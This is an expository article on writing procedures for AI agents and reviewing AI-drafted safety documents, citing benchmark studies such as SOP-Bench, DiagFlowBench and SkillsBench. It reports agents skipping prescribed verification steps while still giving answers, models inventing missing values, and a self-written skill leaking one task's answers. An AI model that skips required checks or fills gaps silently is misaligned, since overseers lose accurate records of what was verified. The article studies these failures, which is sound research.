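"The operator should check the valve" can be an order or advice. Internet engineers addressed this ambiguity in 1997 because software from different companies had to follow the same specifications. Their standard, RFC 2119, defines MUST as an absolute requirement, SHOULD as a recommendation that the reader may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY as an option. A writer who uses these words carefully therefore tells the reader where adaptation is allowed.

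Schabert and Peters tested this style on SOP-Bench, a set of tasks based on business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods or registering patients. An agent receives a procedure, a case and some tools, which are small programs that look up or calculate something. Software checks the agent's answer against the correct one. An Amazon team built the first version (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, *SOP-Bench*, 2025). A Claude model drafted the procedures and people checked them. The team then added distracting detail or tools that looked useful but weren't to some tasks, to imitate real workplaces.

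Two common agent designs completed only 27 and 48 percent of those first tasks on average. Scores have risen since. Schabert and Peters cite 72.4 percent for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3 percent for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and they report higher scores of their own. In a preliminary study, they gave the model DeepSeek V3.2 the same procedures in four forms. The table shows averages over 12 kinds of work. The last column counts a correct answer only if the agent also called at least half of the tools the researchers expected based on the procedure.

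| Form of the procedure | Correct answers | Correct, with the procedure followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Plain text with a list of tools | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| RFC 2119 style | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| RFC 2119 style, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

The gain of almost 22 points came from more than the capitalized keywords, which made almost no difference on their own in early trials. The successful version also named the exact tool and inputs for each step, stated the thresholds for each decision and specified what to do in unusual cases. The writer had to know all of this beforehand. After pilot runs, the researchers also had to correct tool names and faulty branches in the procedures for four kinds of work. They based these corrections on some of the tasks they later used to test the agents, which may have raised the scores.

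### Correct answers by shortcut

With plain procedures, nearly every correct answer came from a run that followed the procedure, but with the more explicit version, 5.1 percent of correct answers came from runs that didn't follow it. Once the text spelled out the thresholds, the model could sometimes work out the answer from the case details without calling the tools.

Shortcuts were most common in a task called "know your business", which requires the agent to verify a company's details. In the main experiment, Kimi K2.5, the strongest model tested, got 71 of 90 cases right when it had the whole procedure at once, but in 34 of those 71 it skipped most or all of the prescribed checks. Like the second nurse who entered a code without checking the medicine, the model did not do what the written procedure required. A bank that has to prove it verified a customer could not use those 34 answers.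 A model that guesses well from the application form would also miss a forged registration that only a lookup would reveal.

A shortcut can also protect the work from a bad procedure. In a warehouse task, the agent had to run a tool that checked whether a package's barcode matched the order. The tool was faulty. It reported a match or mismatch according to whether the order number was odd or even, and it was wrong in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 57 percent when it had the whole procedure, because it ignored the tool and read the right value from the case data. It scored 45 percent when it followed the steps faithfully. A supervisor would probably praise a warehouse worker who stopped trusting a broken scanner and read the label, but nothing indicates that the model knew the tool was broken, and it took similar shortcuts around tools that worked. The researchers discovered the fault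 from the records of the faithful runs and left the task out of their main results.

### One step at a time

The most direct way to prevent shortcuts is to show the agent only one step of the procedure at a time. Schabert and Peters put the procedure on a server, which releases the next step only after the agent carries out the current one and reports what it did. The agent can't skip ahead to a conclusion or decide in advance that a later step is unnecessary.

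The main experiment compared giving the agent one step at a time with giving it the whole procedure at the start. It covered 13 kinds of work and four models, with 15,475 runs between July and August 2026. The table omits video annotation because that procedure's many branches made it hard to tell whether an agent had followed it. Each cell shows the whole-procedure result, then the step-by-step result.

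| Model | Runs that followed the procedure | Correct and followed, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (small) | 76%, 95% | 61.0%, 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86%, 97% | 78.6%, 79.0% |
| GLM 5 | 92%, 99% | 84.8%, 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95%, 99% | 85.5%, 83.8% |

With single steps, the share of runs that reached the correct answer by a shortcut fell from between 2.1 and 4.5 percent to 0.3 percent or less. The small model also reached more correct answers without shortcuts, apparently because it had trouble keeping track of a long document. The three larger models showed no clear gain in accuracy, and their accuracy fell by between 2.5 and 4.7 points if shortcuts count as correct. On the company checks, Kimi K2.5's total fell from 71 correct answers to 54, but the number it reached by doing the checks rose from 37 to 54.

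These figures count an agent as following a procedure if it calls half the expected tools, in any order, even if it ignores what they return. When the researchers applied a stricter test that required every expected tool, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse when given single steps than when given the whole text. The researchers couldn't determine which measure was fairer because the benchmark doesn't list the tools each case actually needs.

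Giving the model one step at a time worked badly where a decision depended on what came later. The share of properly reached answers fell by an average of 21.6 points in sorting videos, which involves many branches, but rose by 39.8 points in detecting faked web traffic, where agents had often ignored the procedure. Each run also cost two to three times as much, because the model had to process the growing conversation again at every step.

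An agent that sees only the current step can't notice that step nine contradicts step four. Schabert and Peters cite research on human organisations which found that strict checklists make work more consistent but leave workers less able to catch errors in the checklist. They expect the same of agents, and warn that a badly specified procedure will produce work that is consistent and wrong. An organisation that takes discretion away from the agent therefore has to check the procedure more carefully.

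### Rules that a solver can check

Some engineers go further and translate rules into mathematical logic. A program called a solver can then test whether a set of data obeys them, without using a language model. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes such a system at Clearsy, a French railway safety company. ETCS, the European Train Control System, uses trackside beacons and radio to tell trains how far and how fast they may go, and it relies on large amounts of data about each line. In 2019, a high-speed train in France took a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100. The national accident investigators then recommended that checks on such data include formal proof tools.

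At Clearsy, a Claude model reads the European specifications and drafts rules in the B mathematical language, which consists of set theory, logic and arithmetic. One rule requires any two beacons in the same group on the same stretch of track to be at least five metres apart. A solver tests every such pair in the database and lists any that are too close. An engineer compares the rule with the specification clause it came from.

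The team tested 42 rules on a database in which it had planted errors. Checks of 28 rules turned up no violations, and checks of seven turned up violations that matched planted errors. The other seven rules had nothing to check. For example, one limited the length of loops, but the database had no loops. The solver reports these cases separately so that readers don't mistake them for passes.

Writing a rule in logic removes its ambiguity but can't show that the rule is right. Lecomte and Germain warn that "a wrong rule lets errors through" and that reviewing the rules remains a human responsibility. Claude's drafts contained plausible mistakes, such as confusing two ways of measuring position on the track. Some early distance rules also ignored the solver's scaling, which turns five metres into 500, so a rule that required 5 would accept beacons five centimetres apart. The team caught the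 mistakes it describes but hasn't reported how many drafts its reviewers rejected, leaving that to a later paper.

The solver also cannot check many of the requirements. Of the 147 that the team extracted from the specifications, it could check 43 from its model of the track, and the team had written rules for 22 of those. The requirements it could not check concern matters such as how the train's own computer reacts or how staff hand over between control centres. Even a perfect rule about beacons tests only the database, so the solver would not detect that a crew had installed a beacon a metre from its recorded position. The tests so far have also used Clearsy's own demonstration data, not data from a working line.

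### Long procedures and unforeseen cases

SOP-Bench's procedures are fairly orderly. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses messier ones, taken from requests that business departments at the Chinese delivery company Meituan had sent to language models. The instructions for a task average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or several pages of text. Staff had built up the procedures bit by bit, and the researchers deliberately kept some of the faulty logic in them.

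The best of 18 models, DeepSeek V3.1 in its reasoning mode, scored 46 out of 100. It got only 132 of the 397 tasks right, but models also received a fifth of a point for a wrong answer in the right format. The researchers chose cases that users had found troublesome, so the test is harder than typical work. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Many errors came from models skipping steps because they wrongly treated a condition as met, or following a general rule when a more specific one took priority. Others came from misinterpreting ordinary speech. When one customer threatened to complain and then said, "I'll let it slide this time", models still recorded a complaint. More precise obligation words would help with the first kind of error but not much with the second, because the difficulty there is in interpreting the case, not the procedure.

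*DIAGFLOWBENCH* (2026), by Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, tests what happens when a procedure has no answer. It contains 1,676 simulated conversations between a machine operator and an AI adviser, based on 50 fault-finding flowcharts from a manufacturer. In half of the conversations, the operator at some point says something the flowchart doesn't cover. The adviser has the full flowchart and an instruction not to choose a step if nothing matches.

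Ten models invented a step in only 2.2 to 8.6 percent of these cases. Far more often they chose a real step that didn't apply, an error the researchers call forced mapping, at rates from 15.7 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 67.4 percent for Qwen3 30B. Suppose a chart for a drifting conveyor belt has no branch for a burning smell, and a model responds to the smell with "check the belt tension." Any automatic comparison with the manual would approve this advice because the step is in the manual, and an operator may trust it for the same reason.

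Models usually recognised questions that had nothing to do with the machine. They did worst when the operator reported a symptom that resembled those in the manual but wasn't covered by it, which is when an operator most needs to be told that the manual has no answer. On the turn after an error, the models named the correct next step at most 9.1 percent of the time, compared with at least 70 percent in conversations without surprises.

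The conversations were synthetic and several of the models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026. But newer and larger models were not reliably better among those tested. When a model's only task was to recognize such cases, forced mapping decreased, but a good deal of it remained. The researchers therefore recommend separately checking whether what the operator said justifies the step.

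### What the human version left out

Somebody usually has to turn a company's procedure into a skill before an agent can follow it, and this exposes gaps that the original leaves its readers to fill. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM Japan, gives the example of a procedure for approving purchases. Staff must confirm that the expense is under $250, and anything over $250 is out of scope, but the procedure doesn't cover an expense of exactly $250. Staff must also ask the purchasing manager for approval, but the procedure doesn't name the manager or specify how to send the request. An employee would fill these gaps by asking a colleague once and remembering the answers.

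A 32-line hiring procedure had larger gaps, including no definition of a business day and no rule for what happens if interviewers disagree or a candidate withdraws. After a developer added what the agent needed, the skill generated from it was about 1,280 lines long. When the company next changes its hiring policy and generates a new skill from the short document, the developer will have to make those additions again.

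Nakayama and colleagues propose storing the technical additions in a separate file and moving the clarifications that people also need, such as what to do at exactly $250, into the procedure. When they revised the procedures in three ways, the stored knowledge already covered 79.5 percent of the new gaps. They also regenerated skills for eight workflows from the improved procedures and stored knowledge, and had a language model judge whether these did the same job as the developer's versions. The share judged equivalent rose from 12 to 58 percent when the judge received the stored knowledge and a report on the differences. Without the report, the share was 29 percent, so much of the increase came from what the judge was told rather than from better skills.

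The list of questions may be more useful than the skill. Resilience engineers say that workers fill gaps in documents without anybody noticing, and trying to automate a document exposes some of those gaps. In this study a developer answered the questions, and the workflows came from sample procedures on the job website Indeed, so no purchasing department could check the answers. If a model fills the gaps with what is usual elsewhere, the procedure will be as explicit as one based on how the site works, and an agent will follow it just as exactly.

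### Whether an agent should stop

No procedure covers every case, so its writer also has to decide what the agent should do when the procedure doesn't fit. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published on 14 September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", September 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

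A resilience engineer would recognise this as working to rule, which staff do in labour disputes to slow an organisation down. An agent that gave up whenever a procedure didn't quite fit could have the same effect, and a company with thousands of outdated procedures would soon have a long queue of failed tasks.

The objection is weaker against prohibitions than against prescribed steps. An agent that may never switch off an alarm can still do most jobs in several ways, but an agent that must open valve A before valve B can't proceed if valve A has been removed. A code could therefore be strict about prohibitions, while procedures use SHOULD for steps whose order doesn't affect safety.

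Engineers can also reply that an agent adapts when it stops and reports why. Gil de Avalle and colleagues count a model as correct when it redirects the operator, passes the problem on or asks a question. An agent faced with a $250 expense could hold the purchase and ask which rule applies. The purchase might wait an hour while somebody corrects the procedure, and the next such expense would go through. The supervisor would also learn that the procedure had a problem, whereas the aircraft mechanics' sign-offs left no record of their workarounds.

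Stopping is safe only if the work can wait. The crew near Halifax could not pause the flight to wait for a better smoke checklist, and a chemical reaction may continue after an agent stops controlling it. For such work, "stop" has to mean bringing the equipment to a safe state, identified in advance by someone who knows the plant.

The agent must also recognise that something is wrong. Even the best model in DiagFlowBench missed almost a fifth of the cases its flowchart didn't cover, and a bad step that runs without an error may give no warning. Instructions can make problems even harder to notice. In their experiment, Schabert and Peters told agents working one step at a time to treat an empty result from a tool as a success. That is reasonable with a benchmark's simulated tools, but when a company screens customers against a list of known fraudsters, an empty result could mean that the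 customer is not on the list or that the search never ran. An agent with the same instruction would approve the customer in both cases.

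## Whether reviewers catch what a fluent draft leaves out

If a procedure doesn't mention a hazard, the workplace may not have it, or the author may never have looked for it. The case for human review assumes that a competent reviewer can usually tell which, but how easily they can do so depends on the kind of error.

### What a reader can and can't see

When a draft contains a false statement, the reviewer has something to check. Canadian HR Reporter notes that Ontario's auditor general found that nine of 20 AI transcription systems for doctors invented clinical information, such as test orders. A doctor who reads that she ordered a blood test may remember that she didn't, or she can check the patient's record.

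A draft that relies on the wrong jurisdiction or standard can be harder to fault because every sentence may be true elsewhere. A reviewer who knows the local law can still check the citations from their desk.

When a draft leaves out something specific to the site, reviewers have no sentence to check. Suppose a company has two storage tanks of the same model, but one shares a vent pipe with equipment that occasionally releases nitrogen, a gas that can suffocate a person without warning. A procedure that calls for one air test before entry might be adequate for the first tank and deadly in the second, where nitrogen can arrive after the test. A reviewer can't tell which tank the procedure suits by reading it carefully, because the text is the same for both.

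A reviewer with general experience would catch more than the text alone reveals, since a good safety professional asks about connected pipes at any tank. But only someone who knows the tank or inspects it can answer. WorkSafeNB tells employers that AI can't replace their knowledge of the workplace, and a reviewer at head office may lack that knowledge too.

### What workers report

In October and November 2026, several trade publications reported that 20 percent of workers had seen an adverse outcome linked to an error in an AI-written safety document. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026), Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026) and the November article in Human Resources Director all describe the same survey, published by TRADESAFE on 6 October. TRADESAFE sells lockout devices and other safety equipment, so it benefits from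 attention to the subject. It polled 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades in September. Of the 399 who had some view of how their organisation creates safety documents, 51 percent said it uses generative AI to help write them.

Thirty-six percent of workers said they had seen a faulty AI-generated safety document. Human Resources Director lists the faults as outdated requirements, vague instructions or missing hazard steps, and EHS Today adds incorrect information. The figure combines omissions with other faults, so it can't show how common omissions are.

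The adverse outcomes were near misses (11 percent), minor injuries (7), failed inspections (6), damage to equipment or property (5) and serious injuries (3). These add up to 32 percent, but only 20 percent of people reported any adverse outcome, so some must have reported more than one. If the percentages refer to all 514 respondents, about 100 people reported an adverse outcome and about 15 reported a serious injury.

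That would also mean that the number of people who had seen an error cause harm was more than half the number who had seen any error. Most mistakes in workplace documents probably hurt nobody, so respondents may have remembered mainly the ones with consequences, or blamed a document for an accident that had other causes. Several workers could also have described the same accident. The survey may also have undercounted errors, because people can't report omissions they didn't notice, and only 31 percent of frontline workers said they could see how their organisation produces its safety documents. Without a matching question about documents that people wrote, the survey can't show that AI made accidents more likely.

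Self-report is better evidence of what people believe about review, and those beliefs differed widely between groups. Among company leaders, 74 percent said someone independently reviews AI drafts before use, compared with 52 percent of supervisors and managers, 36 percent of frontline workers and 23 percent of safety professionals. The difference could arise partly because respondents work at different companies, and some who didn't report a review may not have known of one. Still, safety professionals are among the people most likely to be asked to do such a review.

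### How well AI finds hazards

How much reviewers need to catch depends on how much the models leave out. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT on six consumer products. They asked it to list ways each product could fail, fill in a table of failures and their effects, suggest ways to reduce the risks, and write guidance for designers, users and regulators. They then surveyed product safety professionals about the answers. ChatGPT did better at brainstorming failures and remedies than at the other tasks. Some results contained errors and inconsistencies, and the professionals found the guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish. A sample of other models had similar strengths and weaknesses.

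Brainstorming can help catch omissions, because a long list of possible failures may include one that a tired engineer forgot. It works less well for hazards that come from how parts of a system interact. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out two analyses of such hazards on their own.

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system, then identifies when a command would be dangerous if it came too early, too late or not at all. In Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst describes the functions that make up everyday work, then examines how ordinary variations in several of them could combine to cause trouble. In both methods, each stage uses the results of earlier ones. ChatGPT gave fuller answers than Gemini and kept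 more closely to the requested format, but neither model reasoned about the system as a whole or followed up on its own earlier outputs. At the tank, such a model might list nitrogen as a hazard and mention the shared pipe without connecting the two.

The versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have replaced them. A later test shows more about what happens when site information is missing, although its models are old too. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 450 small programs for construction safety, such as calculators for the clearance a falling worker needs. Another AI model wrote the 150 prompts in the style of safety managers, foremen and workers. The prompts in the style of workers lacked essential values, such as the length of the lanyard that attaches a worker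 to an anchor.

About 85 percent of the programs ran, but about 45 percent of those gave wrong results without any error message. The models invented missing values more often for the informal prompts of foremen and workers than for those of managers. These models were small even when they were new, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. But a stronger model would still lack the length of the lanyard if the prompt omitted it. Future tests should measure how often models output a question or a marked blank when a value is missing.

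### How often people catch errors

The most relevant experiments on human reviewers come from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes the researcher Ratwani as saying that 75 percent of physicians missed the error in similar simulations. He may be describing the same study.

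These results suggest that doctors miss most errors of both kinds. They don't support the idea that people are especially bad at noticing omissions. The comparison may differ for safety procedures, because a doctor answering a patient can usually consult a record, while a manager may have no equivalent record for the machine.

Human review has done much better elsewhere. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Misheard words often produce an odd sentence, which helps a reader spot them. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

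It is harder to say whether fluent prose makes reviewers less careful. People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easier to read, but psychologists have found this mostly in experiments with short, isolated claims. Michigan Tech warns that reviewers rely on grammar and layout but offers no data. The study of patient messages, as Fox and colleagues describe it, compared kinds of error rather than polished and rough drafts, so we can't tell from it how much the polish contributed.

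Readers may trust a document less if they know AI wrote it. In TRADESAFE's survey, 63 percent of respondents said they would trust a safety policy less if they learned that AI had helped write it, and 78 percent said that review by a qualified person increases their trust. But people who say they distrust a document don't necessarily read it more closely, and a reviewer who sees only the company's logo may not know that AI was involved.

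### Whether AI drafts omit more than people do

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven AI scribes, programs that write a doctor's notes from a recording, on eight standard consultations and found that omissions were the most common error. *One note in three* (2026) ran three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure of some kind in 31.3 percent of 565 notes.

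Doctors also leave facts out of their notes. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In one of the collections, missing facts made up 56 percent of all discrepancies. Some of these omissions were probably harmless, since a good short note leaves out a lot on purpose.

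In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records. The AI's summary got the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases, and one of its consistent advantages in those cases was not omitting important information. The AI in these studies worked from a recording or a full record, so the studies don't show how complete a procedure would be if a model wrote it from a one-line prompt.

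### A second model as the reviewer

A company short of reviewers may ask another AI model to check the draft. Fox and colleagues tested this on clinical notes. They started with notes they had checked against transcripts, then removed one fact from some copies and added or altered a fact in others. An AI judge read the transcript and a note and looked for problems. Fox's company, Composo, uses such judges.

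Eight versions of the judge scored the damaged note below the intact version 79 to 94 percent of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50 percent. The judges had the full transcript, so they could have found the missing facts. Asking a model whether anything is missing seems to give it nothing definite to check.

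The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The table shows how often three methods flagged a note without a complete version to compare it with, since none would exist in practice.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, combined from eight readings | 8.3% | 6.5% |
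| List of facts, then a separate check of each | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in a single request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

A judge from the Gemini family, asked only for an overall score, flagged 19.9 percent of notes with omissions and 2.1 percent of intact ones. Even the best method missed almost two-thirds of the flawed notes. Methods that made a list did better than the ordinary judges, but the list may not explain the whole gain, because those methods could reason while the ordinary judges ran with reasoning switched off to limit cost and delay.

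Both list methods failed when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Similarly, a check that looks only for the word "nitrogen" would pass a procedure that includes a nitrogen warning in its introduction but omits continuous air monitoring from the section on entering the tank.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a much simpler task. Researchers altered 240 lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions by adding two wrong answers or removing two right ones, then had AI reviewers correct the lists. The reviewers caught 71 to 86 percent of the wrong additions and 10 to 15 percent of the omissions. A stronger reviewer that could see all the candidate answers narrowed the difference but did not reverse it.

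A factory has no transcript to check a workplace procedure against, so somebody has to list the site's hazards before a model can check the draft for omissions. If the same model writes both the list and the draft from the same one-line prompt, it will probably leave the shared vent pipe out of both.

### At the desk, on the site and in a newcomer's hands

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AI Safety Still Needs Human Review* (2026) advises members to verify a draft's sources, compare it with current policies and equipment, and make sure employees can do the task safely. A reviewer can verify sources at a desk, but has to visit the site to compare the draft with the equipment and run a trial to find out whether somebody can work from the text. The table lists what a reviewer should be able to catch in each of these settings, judging from the information available there.

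| Type of review | False statement | Wrong jurisdiction or standard | Omission specific to the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at a desk | Likely, if the reviewer checks sources | Likely, if the reviewer knows the local law | Unlikely, unless the reviewer knows the site |
| Walk-through with an experienced worker | Likely for claims about equipment | Unlikely | Likely for hazards people can see or remember |
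| Trial by someone new to the task | Likely for instructions that don't work | Unlikely | Likely for missing steps, unlikely for rare hazards |

On a walk-through, the reviewer and a worker follow the draft from one piece of equipment to the next. At one tank, for example, they might see a pipe that the draft doesn't mention, and the worker might recall that nitrogen came through it last winter. They are less likely to find a hazard that appears only on the night shift or during a fault.

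A trial should use a newcomer because an experienced worker can supply a missing step without noticing. A fitter may close a valve out of habit and report that the procedure works, where a newcomer would stop and ask what to do. But a newcomer has no reason to worry about nitrogen, so if none arrives that day, the trial will go smoothly even if the procedure leaves out that hazard. The walk-through should come first, and someone who knows the equipment should make the equipment safe and supervise the trial.

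Neither the walk-through nor the trial would reveal that the procedure cites Ontario law for a site in New Brunswick. A company that can do only one review should choose which one based on what it already knows. For example, an employer using its trade association's local template has less need to check the law and more reason to walk the site.

### An experiment on drafts and reviewers

Researchers could test whether polish hides omissions by removing the same hazard from a rough draft and a polished one. A larger experiment could also test whether reviewers catch more when they visit the site. It would need real workplaces and, for each task, a list of hazards compiled by the crew and checked on site. Researchers would alter some copies of each procedure to include a false statement, cite the wrong law or omit something specific to the site. They would leave other copies intact, because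 otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would appear to have a perfect record.

Rough drafts have both clumsier wording and visible signs of doubt. The experiment should vary these separately, so that some reviewers get fluent text with the author's doubts still marked. If the marks help reviewers notice what is missing and the clumsy wording doesn't, organisations could keep the fluent prose and require models to flag anything they guessed.

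Researchers would then assign reviewers at random to read at a desk, walk through the procedure with a worker or supervise a newcomer's trial. Another desk group would list the hazards they expected before opening the draft. This would test whether the method that helped AI judges also helps people. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper, warns that AI assistance may create blind spots in safety analysis that nobody notices until an accident. Listing hazards first would also address this worry, because reviewers could compare the AI's draft with their own list.

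The researchers would record how long each review took as well as what it found, since walk-throughs might find more only because people spend longer on them. If reviewers caught 30 percent of omissions in rough drafts and 20 percent in polished ones, researchers would need about 290 independent reviews of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

A clear difference of that size would support the worry about fluent drafts. If desk reviewers missed most of the site's hazards whether the draft was rough or polished, but people on the walk-through found them, the main problem would be reviewing at a desk.

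## Whether agents work better with AI-written instructions

Engineers can test instructions written for agents without recruiting reviewers or waiting for accidents. They give an agent the same task with instructions from different authors, or with none, and use an automatic test, called a verifier, to check whether each result is correct. Several teams published such comparisons in 2026, and most found that instructions a model wrote in advance did little to improve an agent's success, though some of the reasons are unrelated to the quality of the text.

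### Context files for coding agents

In February 2026, Gloaguen and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, tested context files on two sets of tasks. The first set was 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark of problems reported in popular Python projects whose developers had not written context files. The researchers built the second set, 138 tasks, from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had. Each of four agents attempted every task without a context file, and again with one it had generated using its recommended command. The agents also attempted the second set with the developers' files. An agent succeeded at a task if its code passed all the tests.

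On SWE-bench Lite, the AI-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points. On the new tasks they lowered it by 2 points, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the difference of about four points between the AI-written and developers' files was (p = 0.038). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about four times in a hundred. The table shows success rates on the new tasks.

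| Model | No file | AI-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounts for the entire average loss from AI-written files; the other three models gained slightly on average. The advantage of developer-written files is more even across models, with three scoring 5 to 6.5 points higher with them than with AI-written files. But each agent attempted each task only once, and the team made four such comparisons, so a single p-value of 0.038 is weak evidence.

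The effect on cost is much clearer. AI-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 percent on the new tasks. Developer-written files raised it by as much as 19 percent.

Costs rose because the agents followed the instructions in the files. For example, they used a Python tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project. So a failure to follow instructions doesn't explain why the agents' success rate didn't improve.

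A better explanation is that AI-written files mostly repeated what an agent could find for itself. Nearly all the files from three of the four models included an overview of the project, but agents with a context file took about as many steps to reach the code that needed changing as agents without one. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation and ran three of the agents again, AI-written files now improved performance by 2.7 percent on average and did better than the developers' files.

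A model can write a useful summary of a project, but the summary adds little if the next agent can read the same files. Developers can add information that the project's files lack, such as a convention the team agreed on. Having a stronger model write the summary doesn't overcome this limit. When the two weaker agents received files written by the stronger models, their performance improved by 2 percent on SWE-bench Lite and worsened by 3 percent on the new tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving out AI-written context files for now, and limiting human-written ones to instructions that the project's documentation lacks.

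### What a context file can't supply

A smaller experiment in July 2026 also found no benefit to correctness. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, all from three Python projects. Claude Code solved 53.3 percent without a context file and 55.6 percent with the developers' file in its prompt. Codex solved 58.8 percent without the file and 56.9 percent with it. In another condition, the agents could look things up in a wiki. Software had generated the wikis for two of the projects, so for those projects the condition was partly a test of AI-written text. The wikis didn't help either, but they were 10 to 18 times as long as the developers' files, so the experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of its length.

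With so few tasks, the experiment would miss even a 30-point effect about two times in five. The failures Khatri examined are more informative than the averages. In one task, the code had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. The agent had chosen the wrong design, and no fact about the project would have corrected it. Khatri reran this task and another near miss with both agents, and the context file never turned a failure into a success.

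The developers' instruction file for a compiler called opshin warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it. Average working time fell from about 45 minutes to 34, a benefit that a success rate doesn't measure. The warning may explain the change, but the comparison covers only five tasks and the difference could be chance. People learn how long the tests take by waiting for them to finish, and a model that had only read the folders would probably have left the warning out.

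### Skills that one session writes for another

SkillsBench, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, has 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. The researchers tested AI-written skills using two separate sessions of the same model. In the creator session, an agent receives the task and Anthropic's guide to writing skills. It may inspect the files as needed, but its prompt includes the instruction "Do not solve the task directly." It then writes one or more skills for that type of task. A fresh solver session attempts the task with those skills but without the creator's reasoning.

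The creator has seen the work environment but hasn't tried the tasks, like a coding agent that writes a context file after only reading the folders. Li and colleagues tested this setup with three agents.

| Agent and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

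Compared with having no skill, agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they wrote themselves and 18.2 to 24.8 points higher with skills that human experts had curated. A few runs with self-written skills were missing. If the scores count these runs as failures, they explain at most about three points of the drop for Gemini and one point for the others.

Curated skills probably help agents more than ordinary human-written skills would. The team chose skills from the top quarter for quality, and reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. Reviewers screened the task descriptions for AI-written text, but they judged the skills on whether they were correct and general. People therefore approved the curated skills but did not necessarily write them.

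### Why the self-written skills did badly

Li and colleagues audited execution traces (records of what the agents did) from runs where scores differed most between conditions. In 10 of the 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent solving the task never listed, opened or mentioned the skills. Unopened skills can explain why a score didn't rise, but they can't explain an 11-point fall, so most of the drop for these two agents remains unexplained.

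With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took the place of doing the task, because the creator session that wrote the skill and the solver session that was meant to use it shared a single trial. One task was to convert a 3D scene to another file format. The creator produced a correct file and checked it, but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The record ends while the creator was still writing the skill, before the solver had produced anything. Claude Code passed the same task when it had no skill to write, so this failure reflects the effort of writing instructions rather than their quality.

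The clearest success came from what Li and colleagues call leakage. On a task to fix a web app's visual stability, Claude Code passed with the skill it had written itself and failed with the curated one. The session that wrote the skill had inspected the app and named the exact components at fault, the identifiers the verifier would check and the order in which to make the repairs. Benchmark designers have good reason to object, since a skill should help with a whole class of tasks and this one gave the answers to a single task. But factory workers need a procedure that names the air lines on their own machine. Here, the model's close inspection of the app produced instructions that worked for it, though part of the gain must have come from having two sessions work on the same problem.

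### A mass wrong by a factor of a thousand

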